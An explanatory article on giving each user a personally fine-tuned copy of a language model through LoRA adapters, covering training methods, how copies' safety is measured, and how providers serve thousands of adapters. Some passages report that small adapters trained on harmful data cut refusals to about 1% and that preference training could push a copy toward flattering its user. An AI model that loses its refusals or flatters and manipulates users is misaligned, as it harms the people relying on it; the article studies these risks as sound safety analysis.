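# Per-User Fine-Tuning of Language Models and the Safety of Individual Copies

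## What does it mean to give each user their own copy of a model?

Per-user fine-tuning adapts a language model to one person by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. A provider starts with a base model, a shared model already trained to be helpful and safe, and trains it a little further on material from a single user. Doing this for every customer produces many slightly different models instead of one. Most widely used assistants adapt to people in other ways, and the difference matters for safety.

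*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a user, Maya, who has talked to her assistant for most of a year. She has told it that her cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez of Lakeside Cardiology, that she has a severe penicillin allergy, and that she went vegetarian in 2024. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the assistant needs some other way to recall these facts.

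The simplest method is to write them down in a short file of notes. The file goes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, ahead of whatever Maya types. ChatGPT's memory works roughly like this. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process goes through a user's past chats and turns them into notes that serve as context for new conversations. The user can read a summary and correct it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete.

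A year of conversation won't fit comfortably in a prompt, though. Retrieval memory keeps old messages or notes in a store outside the model and searches the store when a question comes in. If Maya asks who her cardiologist is, the search finds the message that names Dr. Vasquez and pastes it into the prompt. Claude can search past chats this way, separately from its saved topics. Notes and retrieval aren't always clearly distinct. OpenAI says ChatGPT selects, for each response, whatever is relevant from saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps.

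The remaining method is to train the model on facts about Maya until it answers "Dr. Elena Vasquez" with no information about Maya in the prompt. This is in-weight memory, which stores information about a user in the model's parameters instead of in text that the model reads.

Only this last method, changing the weights, makes a different model. If f is the model and W is its weights, then with notes or retrieval Maya gets f(W, her notes + her question), and her neighbour gets the same f and W with other notes. With changed weights, she gets f(W′, her question), and nobody else has W′. Notes can also change an assistant's behaviour, sometimes for the worse, but anyone who has the shared model and the notes can read the notes first and reproduce what Maya's assistant does. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls text memory addressable and transparent for this reason, while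 another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), describes memory inside the model as harder to inspect and edit.

A provider can train personalized weights for all users together, for groups of users, or for each user separately. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that train one shared set of extra weights on everybody's data, with something like a user ID to tell people apart, from systems that train a separate set for each user. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) adds a middle level, where a provider sorts users into personas and adapts the model to each persona. Shared weights leave one model to test, and personas leave perhaps a few dozen. Separate weights for each user are the hardest case because there are as many models to test as there are users.

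### How a small adapter changes a large model

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying a list of k numbers by one of these matrices produces a list of d numbers. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures the probability the model assigned to the correct next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Fine-tuning continues this process on an existing model with a smaller dataset. If the provider fine-tunes every weight for each user, each user's copy is as large as the original, or about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

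Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is now the commonest one. It freezes the original matrix W and trains only a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. But the provider trains and stores only the thin matrices, which hold dr + rk = r(d + k) numbers where W holds dk. The price is a restriction on the correction: it can push the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs few directions, and the guess held up surprisingly well. On a task of turning English questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.4% accuracy with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64. (They warn that a small rank won't do for everything,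 a new language for example.)

At rank 8, the correction to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same sizes to illustrate the count. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so correcting two matrices in each layer takes 64 corrections, or 4.19 million numbers. At two bytes each, these take up about 8.4 MB, roughly 1/1,700 of the 14 GB base model.

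Adapter size varies with the setup. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, uses rank 16 on every projection matrix of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each adapter has 17.4 million numbers and takes up 35 MB.

Such a set of added weights is called an adapter. It changes the behaviour of a frozen base model, and a server can swap it in and out. The base model together with Maya's adapter is her personal copy. A server doesn't have to store this copy as a full model, because it can keep one W for everyone and add the effect of BA when her request arrives. Both methods are mathematically equivalent, so she talks to the same model either way. All the personal copies that one provider runs make up its fleet, and the saving in storage makes a fleet affordable. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 GB, compared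 with 35 TB for a hundred full ones.

A copy can behave very differently from the base even though its adapter is only 8.4 MB. The product BA can change every entry of W, and it takes part in every computation, whether or not the question concerns the user, which Li describes by saying that a LoRA has no address. There is also direct evidence that small adapters can undo a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith trained low-rank adapters on deliberately harmful data. The base models had refused all the unsafe instructions, and the adapted ones refused about 1%. Maya's messages are nothing like that data, so we can't infer from this result what her adapter would do.

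An adapter's effect also depends on its base model. When Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters from one version of Qwen3-4B to a refreshed version with the same architecture, the files loaded without trouble, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. The new combination gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. A provider that updates its base model therefore changes every user's copy at once, even if it leaves the adapters unchanged.

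### What the training puts there

Work on personal copies involves three kinds of weight change. The most direct is training on the user's own text, so that the model writes or chooses as that person would. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a private adapter on top of Llama-2-7B for each of the 100 users with the longest histories in a public benchmark. The histories consisted of items such as film tags, product ratings and headlines. Most pairs of users' adapters had a cosine similarity between about 0.4 and 0.7, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The adapters therefore differ, but this figure doesn't measure how differently the copies behave. Each adapter also covered only a single task, so it was far from a general assistant.

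Preference updates train on the user's judgments instead of their text. Maya rates responses, or picks the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind she favours. In-weight memory is meant to store facts in the model's weights. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train one adapter per user to answer questions about that user's past sessions without notes in the prompt.

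The three kinds of training differ more in their aims than in their results. An adapter trained to imitate Maya's emails will also learn some facts from them, even if nobody intended it, and one adapter could receive all three kinds of training. The distinction is still useful because each kind threatens a different part of safety.

### What safety means for a copy, and how to measure it

Safety here means that the copy refuses harmful requests, is honest (which includes admitting ignorance), does not flatter or manipulate its user, and does not reveal one user's data to another.

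Refusal has by far the most developed tests. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe prompts, ten in each of 44 categories such as terrorism, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. They ran the prompts through a model and had a second model judge whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests that the tested model carries out. In the benchmark's original validation, the judge's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 81%. That is decent, but judging errors could still affect a comparison between two copies that differ by only a few points.

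Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a worse problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Their judge of compliance and their judge of whether the response itself is harmful gave different results. They also fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some of these models then answered dangerous requests with a single letter, which the harmfulness judge often marked unsafe. This matters for personal copies because much personalization research trains on film tags and star ratings, which are also very short answers in a fixed format. A copy that answers a request for bomb instructions with a film tag such as "dark comedy" has lost some competence, but a careless test could record that as lost safety. A test can also make a copy look better than it is, since a copy that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score,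 so a fair test includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

One useful way to test honesty is to ask the model about things nobody told it. Maya never mentioned her salary, so the right answer to "what do I earn?" is that the assistant has no record of it. Fang and colleagues used a benchmark in which 339 of 1,438 questions are of this sort. Their personal adapters scored 88% on these questions, but only 1% without training examples of declining to answer. The errors were generally specific inventions, such as salaries and body weights. The judge again made mistakes, as about a fifth of the answers it marked as fabrications were valid admissions of ignorance.

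Flattery is harder to measure. A common test asks a factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has voiced a wrong opinion, and counts how often the answer shifts toward that opinion. Tests for manipulation usually measure what human participants believe or choose before and after a conversation. Neither Fraser and colleagues nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues test for any of this. A copy could pass every test in their studies and still tell Maya whatever she likes to hear. This gap is uncomfortable because a preference update trains the copy on what she likes to hear.

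To test whether Maya's data stays in her own copy, a tester can ask another user's copy questions about her and count the correct answers beyond what guessing would produce. This kind of leak should be rare with separate adapters, unless a server loads the wrong adapter or merges several into one. Membership inference is a subtler test, in which the tester uses the model's confidence on a record to infer whether that record was in the training data. If the tester does better than chance, the weights contain recoverable information about the training data. Chen and colleagues concede that such attacks can still target a LoRA-tuned model after the phone has deleted the user's labelled history.

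### What a test of the base model covers

Providers test a model's safety before they release it. In a fleet, they test the base model W, but Maya uses W + BA. The test results apply to her copy at first, because LoRA sets B to zero before training, so the untrained adapter changes nothing. From the first training step on, her copy drifts, meaning that its behaviour moves away from the base model's. Once every user has a trained adapter, no user runs the model that the provider tested.

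Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that a provider cannot estimate a copy's safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the base model's score. Fraser and colleagues trained two models on two harmless general-purpose datasets, and compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, with four models and five datasets, found that safety generally got worse in the first rounds of training and then partly recovered. One of their models, which had started out rather harmful, ended up safer. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) likewise reports no consistent direction across adapter methods and base models. Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of harm, while LLaMA's safety held up best.

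Testing one copy also doesn't show whether the next one is safe. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. In the case with the widest spread, the five models carried out between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. Users' copies also differ in their training data, so the spread among them would probably be wider, but none of these experiments trained on a single person's history, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

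*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that something similar already happens with public models, when organizations adopt fine-tuned versions from public hubs without repeating the original's safety training. But anyone can download and test a public fine-tune. Testing Maya's copy with 440 prompts means giving a tester access to an adapter that holds traces of a year of private conversation.

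## How is a model trained to fit one user?

The most direct way for a provider to produce Maya's adapter is to train it from scratch on her own history, but this is slow and makes little use of other users' data. Later methods reuse parts of other people's adapters or use a separate network to generate hers in one step. With these methods, less and less of her copy comes from training on her data.

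Researchers compare most of the methods on LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a public benchmark built from real people's records. In one task, the model reads a film description and predicts which of 15 tags a particular user would choose. In other tasks, it sorts news articles into categories, predicts a product rating, guesses which of two papers a researcher would cite, or writes a headline, a paper title or a tweet as the user would. None of the tasks involves a conversation. Written answers are scored with ROUGE, which measures their overlap with the words the user wrote.

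### A private adapter for each user

Most later work builds on or competes with One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) OPPU has two steps, and the first teaches the task to a model that everyone will share. The trainers take other users' questions and answers, such as film descriptions with the tags those people chose, and adjust a LoRA adapter to lower the loss:

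loss = −log p(correct answer | question)

The loss is 2.3 if the model gives the correct tag a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The trainers then merge this adapter into the weights and freeze the result. In the second step, they attach a new adapter for Maya and train it to lower the same loss on her history alone. If her history contains no questions, only text such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next word of that text.

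Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the shared step. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, reran OPPU on film tags with the model Llama-2-7B. It got 3.2% right without any training, 47.0% after learning the task from other users, and 61.9% with private adapters. The private adapters account for about 15 of the 59 points gained. A provider using this method would fine-tune its original model twice to produce Maya's copy, though it could at least test the shared model from the first round.

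A large fleet needs a lot of compute and storage because each user has a private adapter. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that, for product ratings, each user's adapter takes about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor and 17 MB to store. At that rate, a million users would require about 38 years of processor time, not counting later updates.

### Assembling or generating an adapter

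Personalized Pieces, or Per-Pcs, trains adapters for only a few users. Tan and colleagues sorted users into 50 clusters by the content of their histories and trained an OPPU adapter for the most active user in each. They call these users sharers, and the method assumes that they consent. They then split each sharer's adapter into pieces, one pair of matrices B and A for each layer it changes. For each piece, they also trained a gate, a list of numbers, for about 50 steps to match the kind of input on which the piece is useful.

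To build Maya's adapter, the system runs her history through the model. At each layer, it compares the model's internal activations with all the gates, picks the best-matching pieces and adds them up:

ΔW = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …

The weights w depend on how well each gate matched. The layer's output, computed with the new pieces, goes to the next layer, where the selection of pieces repeats. Maya's adapter needs no training, and the provider stores only which pieces she got and in what proportions.

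Tan and colleagues report that Per-Pcs reached 99.28% of OPPU's performance on the classification tasks with a seventh of the computation and 1/38 of the storage. Sui and colleagues found a much larger gap when they ran both methods on film tags. Per-Pcs scored 50.3%, not far above the 47.0% that the shared model scored with no personal data. Per-Pcs also weakens the separation between users, because Maya's copy contains weights trained on other users' histories.

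A hypernetwork does without the pieces and outputs Maya's matrices B and A directly. In Profile-to-PEFT, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, its input is an encoded profile of the user. Training takes place on many other users beforehand. For each of them, the hypernetwork H writes an adapter, the language model uses that adapter to answer some of the person's questions, and the trainers adjust H to lower the average of

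−log p(answer | question; W + H(profile))

Once the hypernetwork H is trained, a single pass through it produces an adapter for someone it has never seen. This is particularly useful on phones, because training even a small LoRA means sending error signals back through the whole base model. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) reports that this is generally infeasible on a phone for the best on-device models.

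It isn't clear how personal these adapters are. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, compared the adapters that Profile-to-PEFT wrote for different users and found a cosine similarity of 0.998. In the original OPPU experiments, most pairs of adapters lay between about 0.4 and 0.7. Yet the nearly identical adapters raised accuracy on the citation task from 52.4% to 68.9%. Either very small differences between them matter a great deal, or much of the gain comes from something that all users share. (Xie and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own, so this may not be Profile-to-PEFT at its best.)

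Their own hypernetwork, WASP, reads raw interactions instead of a summary, and its adapters differ more, with a similarity of 0.572. It also rewrites the adapter as Maya goes on using the assistant. For each user, the system keeps a state Z of fixed size, and when a new batch of interactions arrives, the hypernetwork starts from

(1 − Λ)Z⁰ + ΛZ_previous

Here Z⁰ is a starting state common to all users, and the learned gate Λ sets how much of Maya's old state to keep. The hypernetwork combines the result with the new batch to produce an updated state and a new adapter. To save computation, the system can delay an update until the current adapter's advantage over the unpersonalized model has shrunk enough. It never rereads the old history, so updates don't take more computation as the history grows. Retraining with OPPU takes more than 100 times as much computation once the history reaches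 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

Regularly updating the adapter improves results only slightly. On Amazon reviews, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.279 without personalization, 0.329 with an adapter made from only the first batch, and 0.336 with regular updates. Updates also make safety harder to check, because a test of Maya's copy covers only the adapter she has that day.

*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) applies a hypernetwork to a stream of chat sessions. It also explains that a provider can't simply make one adapter per session and merge them, because each session's signal shrinks roughly as 1/√N when N adapters are merged. After 100 sessions, each would keep about a tenth of its strength.

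### Training on what a user prefers

The methods so far learn from Maya's history. Preference updates use her choices between responses instead, and a reward model can turn many such choices into a score r(x, y) for any response y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts r to lower −log P for the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so if Maya was shown two bad answers, the less bad one gets the higher score, and the scores don't show that both were bad.

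A separate reward model for each user could in principle learn any taste, but hardly anyone supplies enough comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset in which people judge chatbots' answers, users average six conversations each. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore keep the personal part very small:

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

All users share the two scoring functions φ, and only the weights w are specific to Maya. Cai and colleagues also train the starting values of w so that one small adjustment on a few comparisons brings the score close to a new user's taste.

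Another option is a single reward model conditioned on the user. It has no personal weights and takes a description of her as an extra input, r(x, y, e), where e may be a written persona, her earlier choices or a learned list of numbers. Variational preference learning is a version of this that allows for uncertainty about the user. From Maya's comparisons D, an encoder network produces a probability distribution q(z | D) over possible descriptions z, instead of a single description. Training maximizes

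E_q[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the model predicts her choices well. The second subtracts a penalty for moving q away from p, a standard distribution that represents users in general. A few comparisons should therefore move q only a little.

So far, personal reward models have predicted users' choices little better than a single shared model. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues predicted 64.4% of choices correctly with a shared reward model, 64.3% with variational preference learning and 64.9% with their own method. On summaries of Reddit posts, where each user supplied about 100 comparisons, the figures were 67.8%, 67.6% and 68.8%. For the 10% of PRISM users whose choices their method predicted worst, accuracy was about 38%, which is below random guessing, although some of that must be chance because there were so few test comparisons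 per person.

A reward model doesn't change the assistant by itself. The provider could use it to rank several draft answers and show Maya the best one, which leaves the weights alone. To change the weights, the provider has her copy answer a prompt several times, scores the answers, and adjusts the adapter for each answer y in proportion to

(r_u(x, y) − average score) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) is the change to the adapter's numbers that makes y more likely. Answers that score above average therefore become more likely, and answers below average less likely. A penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model holds this back. If training ran to its ideal end, the copy's probabilities would be

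p_copy(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(r_u(x, y)/β)

With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another becomes 7.4 times more likely, relative to that other answer, than it was in the base model. With β = 0.5, the factor is 55. A small error in the reward model, or a slight bias toward flattery learned from Maya, can therefore change the fine-tuned model's behaviour substantially.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same result without a separate reward model. It uses β log(p_copy/p_base) as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the adapter directly on Maya's pairs. Cai and colleagues don't train an assistant in either way. They measure how well a reward model predicts choices, so their results don't show how an assistant trained on its scores would behave.

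### How much of an adapter is personal?

Cai and colleagues' design, with large shared parts and a few numbers for each user, also works for adapters. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations on users' questions with and without relevant personal information in the prompt. The differences had one direction in common, and the rest varied from user to user. Some of the common part may be the effect of adding any text to the prompt. Still, when they trained a shared shift in activations on everyone's data and added a small personal shift for each user, they roughly matched OPPU with 92.3% fewer parameters.

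Sui and colleagues looked for shared structure in the weights themselves. They trained OPPU adapters for between 49 and 101 users on each of four LaMP tasks. Each adapter changes 64 matrices, and each change D can push a layer's output in some of 4,096 independent directions. Sui and colleagues set some users aside and found the 32 directions that the remaining users' adapters relied on most. They then calculated how much of each unseen user's adapter lay along those directions:

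coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Q holds the 32 directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, called the energy. The shared directions captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the energy of unseen users' adapters. Random directions captured 0.78%, which is 32 out of 4,096.

This could mean that people's tastes are similar, or only that adapters trained on the same task from the same base model turn out similar. To distinguish these explanations, Sui and colleagues pooled the users' training examples and randomly reassigned them to pseudo-users, keeping the group sizes the same. They trained an adapter for each pseudo-user, took the 32 main directions of these adapters, and measured how well those directions covered the real users' adapters.

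| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

A shuffled group mixes examples from different people, so it doesn't reflect any one person's taste. Its directions must come from what everyone's data has in common, or from the base model and the training procedure. These directions account for two thirds to four fifths of the coverage, and keeping each person's examples together adds the remaining 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points. Some of the structure therefore comes from real people, but less than the headline figure suggests.

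Energy is also a poor measure of what an adapter does. In a separate test on film tags, Sui and colleagues estimated which corrections to the model's activations would help with new questions. Eight shared directions accounted for only 12.9% of the energy of these corrections but 34.7% of the benefit that carried over from a user's history. Similarly, a rare harmful behaviour could come from the part of an adapter that the 32 directions miss, which holds a third or more of its energy.

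The method they built on these findings, LINEUP, has a bank of 32 small shared adapters, trained on other users. Maya's history selects some of them, and each question she asks activates four. A personal correction to the model's activations h comes on top:

h′ = h + Vc

In LINEUP, all users share the matrix V, and c is a list of eight numbers fitted to Maya's history in ten training steps. In the same comparison, OPPU trains 4.19 million numbers per user. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs about 151 MB in total and OPPU needs 8.6 GB.

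LINEUP beat OPPU and every other method tested on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. The eight numbers contribute little to this. On film tags, the method scored 64.5% with them and 63.4% without them. When Sui and colleagues also chose the candidate adapters at random instead of by the user's history, accuracy fell to 49.7%. Most of the personalization therefore comes from the history, which the system has to keep in some form to choose the adapters. Sui and colleagues' storage figure of 16 bytes per user covers only the eight numbers.

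The experiments used a separately trained bank for each narrow task, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant, whose users ask for very different things. They also didn't measure safety, so they don't show whether copies built from shared parts refuse or flatter users any differently from OPPU's copies.

### What training gains over retrieval

Retrieval places a user's relevant records in the prompt and needs no training on that user. OPPU, which trains a private adapter for each user, didn't clearly beat retrieval when used alone. In Tan and colleagues' original experiments, retrieving four records gave better results than the adapter on five of the seven tasks. On film tags, retrieval scored 62.2%, the adapter 60.0%, and the two together 64.5%.

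The adapter had a clearer advantage when the history contained nothing close to the question. Tan and colleagues limited each user's history to the 100 records least similar to the question. On the citation task, a model given one retrieved record scored 62.6%, worse than the 65.9% of a model with no personal data, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a general habit from records that would only distract a model if they were put in its prompt.

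The comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to training:

| Test | No personal data | Text in the prompt | OPPU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, Llama-2-7B (Sui and colleagues) | 47.0% | 55.2% (one record) | 61.9% | 64.5% (LINEUP) |
| News categories, Llama-2-7B (Sui and colleagues) | 78.3% | 81.7% (one record) | 80.1% | 82.2% (LINEUP) |
| Average of three classification tasks, Qwen2.5-7B (Xie and colleagues) | 55.7% | 62.5% (full history) | 64.8% | 74.2% (WASP) |
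| The same tasks, for users least like those in training (Xie and colleagues) | 56.1% | 62.1% (full history) | 59.6% | 70.2% (WASP) |

Both studies probably underestimate how well text in the prompt works. Sui and colleagues retrieved only one record, although Tan and colleagues had generally found that more records help. Xie and colleagues supplied the full history, but their shared model had been trained on the tasks without any history in the prompt, so it had not been trained to use one. Even so, supplying the full history worked better than OPPU for the users least like those in training.

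Such handicaps seem unlikely to fully explain WASP's 11.7-point lead over the full history in the first of these tests. But WASP never trains on Maya's data. Its advantage comes from a hypernetwork trained on many other people's data, so the best current LaMP scores don't support the idea that each user needs private training. The methods barely differed on writing tasks, where average ROUGE-1 was 0.360 without personal data, 0.358 with the full history, 0.360 with OPPU and 0.370 with WASP.

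Personal weights may matter more where users disagree about the same input. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) collected tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether a post is hateful or a joke is funny. With Flan-T5, personal LoRA adapters matched their users' answers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for prompts containing three of the user's past answers. Those three were chosen at random, which is a weak form of prompting. The hate-speech tasks are also relevant to safety, because an adapter that fits a user well on them has learned that person's threshold for what counts as abuse.

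The LaMP results all come from models with about 7 billion parameters. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* notes that examples in the prompt work well in larger models but less well than fine-tuning in smaller ones. Per-user fine-tuning should therefore help most on phones, and least in the large hosted assistants that already have notes and retrieval.

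## How are thousands of personal adapters served, and who runs them today?

Large hosted assistants lack personal adapters for reasons other than the cost of serving them. Since 2023, engineers have known how to run thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor (GPU) at nearly the speed of the base model, and adapters for a million users would fit on a few servers. Yet the best-documented commercial service that trains weights on its customers' data trains them for teams rather than individuals, and the assistants whose memory is best documented adapt to people through text.

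### Sharing one pass through the base model

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the GPU's computing units sit idle. Servers therefore process many users in a batch, reading the weights once and applying them to everyone's input. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured the gain. With short texts, producing the next token took 11 milliseconds for one user and 13 for a batch of 32, so the GPU produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the times were 17 and 34 milliseconds, and the gain fell to 16 times because the model has to look back over each user's text separately.

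Batching normally works only if all the users have the same model. If the provider merges Maya's adapter into the weights, nobody else can share her pass through them. But the server can leave the adapter separate, since

W′x = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the list of numbers that reaches a layer from Maya's conversation. For a batch of users, the output for user i is

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

All users share the same W, so the server can combine their inputs and compute every Wxᵢ in one large matrix multiplication. It then adds each user's own term. With a rank of 8 and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, Aᵢ shrinks 4,096 numbers to 8 and Bᵢ expands them again. Together, these two steps take about 0.4% as many multiplications as computing Wxᵢ.

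The server multiplies x by A and then multiplies the result by B, because computing BA first would require a full-size matrix for each user and lose the saving.

The personal terms are still awkward to compute on a GPU, which handles a few large jobs much better than many small ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the multiplication that handles W for the whole batch can't also apply a different adapter for each user. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes early systems that launched a separate GPU operation for each request, which left the hardware underused. Punica instead uses a single operation that finds each user's matrices in memory and processes them all in parallel. It groups requests that use the same adapter and reads that adapter once.

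Personal copies are the hardest case for this design, because nearly every request in a batch needs a different adapter. Chen, Ye and colleagues tested this case with 64 requests, each using a different adapter. The operation took 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64, compared with about 42 for a single request. But the time for a whole layer was roughly the same whether the requests shared one adapter or each had its own.

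On a 7-billion-parameter model, Punica produced 1,044 tokens per second regardless of how requests were spread over adapters. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, produced 1,140 on the base model with no adapters. The two programs differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that giving every user a separate adapter reduces speed by about 8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second and vLLM produced 457. At the time, vLLM couldn't mix adapters in a batch, and its speed fell to between 21 and 25 tokens per second when requests needed different ones. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the program can now process requests for several adapters, and for the unmodified base model, at the same time.

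### Moving adapters between disk, main memory and GPU

A GPU with 80 GB of memory can't hold a large number of adapters. The base model takes up 14 GB, and most of the rest goes to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps all adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for the current batch. While the GPU processes that batch, the system uses the queue to predict which adapters the next one will need and starts copying them.

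Copying a whole adapter takes about 2 milliseconds, according to Chen, Ye and colleagues, while producing one token for a batch takes around 30. Punica starts the copy when a request arrives and continues processing the other users' requests. The new adapter is ready by the time the GPU has finished their next token.

An adapter also takes up surprisingly little room on the GPU. S-LoRA stores adapters and the KV cache in one pool of memory, which it divides into pages of equal size so that loading and unloading don't leave unusable gaps. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a page holds 4,096 numbers. Each token of conversation fills two pages per layer, and each thin matrix of rank 8 fills eight. Maya's adapter corrects two matrices in each layer and so has four thin ones, which fill 32 pages. It therefore needs as much GPU memory as 16 tokens of conversation, or about a dozen words. (Newer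 models often store less per token, so the equivalent would be somewhat longer for them.)

This is why the number of stored adapters hardly affects speed. Sheng and colleagues measured requests completed per second on one 80 GB GPU, with a 7-billion-parameter model and rank-8 adapters:

| Adapters available | S-LoRA | vLLM with merged full copies | Swapping adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
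| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

Increasing the number of adapters from 5 to 2,000 reduced throughput by about 5%. A batch can hold only so many requests, so the number of adapters in use at once stops growing even as more are stored. In a separate test, merging an adapter into the model's weights was faster than applying it separately when the GPU served only one adapter, but slower with more than two because of the time spent switching between them.

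The traffic in these tests was artificial, with some adapters much more popular than others. For a more realistic test, Sheng and colleagues used logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They treated each chatbot as an adapter, which gave them only about 26. A personal fleet would spread its requests over far more adapters. But people tend to send several messages in a row, so an adapter the server loads for Maya's first message can stay loaded for the rest of the conversation.

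The conversations themselves are the main limit on throughput. Punica caps a batch at 32 requests because larger batches make every user wait longer for little extra output. If the KV cache fills up before the batch reaches that size, Punica moves the newest request to another GPU, which recomputes that user's cache from the text.

Settings can impose a much lower limit. By default, vLLM keeps only one adapter in GPU memory, with a rank of at most 16, according to KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*. A provider that kept the one-adapter default would lose the benefit of mixing users in a batch. Raising the maximum rank uses more memory, since vLLM allocates memory according to that maximum. Adapters are therefore easier to serve if they all have the same small rank, even if some users would benefit from a larger one.

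With more users, main memory runs out as well. The largest server in Sheng and colleagues' tests had 670 GB, enough for about 80,000 adapters of Maya's size. Storing more than that requires disks or cloud storage. Ray is a framework for running AI programs on many machines. In its *Multi-LoRA deployment*, each server fetches adapters from cloud storage, keeps a limited number and discards the least recently used ones. Dynamo, serving software described in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, can also send a request to a machine that already holds the right adapter. This avoids a download, but the machine with Maya's adapter may be busier than others.

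### What a million copies would take

The storage a fleet needs is the size of one copy times the number of users. The sizes below come from earlier experiments and examples.

| What the provider stores per user | Size of one | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full 7-billion-parameter model | 14 GB | 14 PB (14,000 TB) |
| Rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| OPPU adapter for product ratings | 17 MB | 17 TB |
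| Rank-16 adapter on every projection matrix of a phone-sized model | 35 MB | 35 TB |

The 8.4 TB for the smallest adapters fits on the drives of one ordinary server. Backups and old versions would multiply this. If Maya complains about something her assistant told her in March, the provider can only reproduce it with her adapter from March. Keeping a weekly version of every adapter for a year would take about 437 TB, still far less than one set of full copies.

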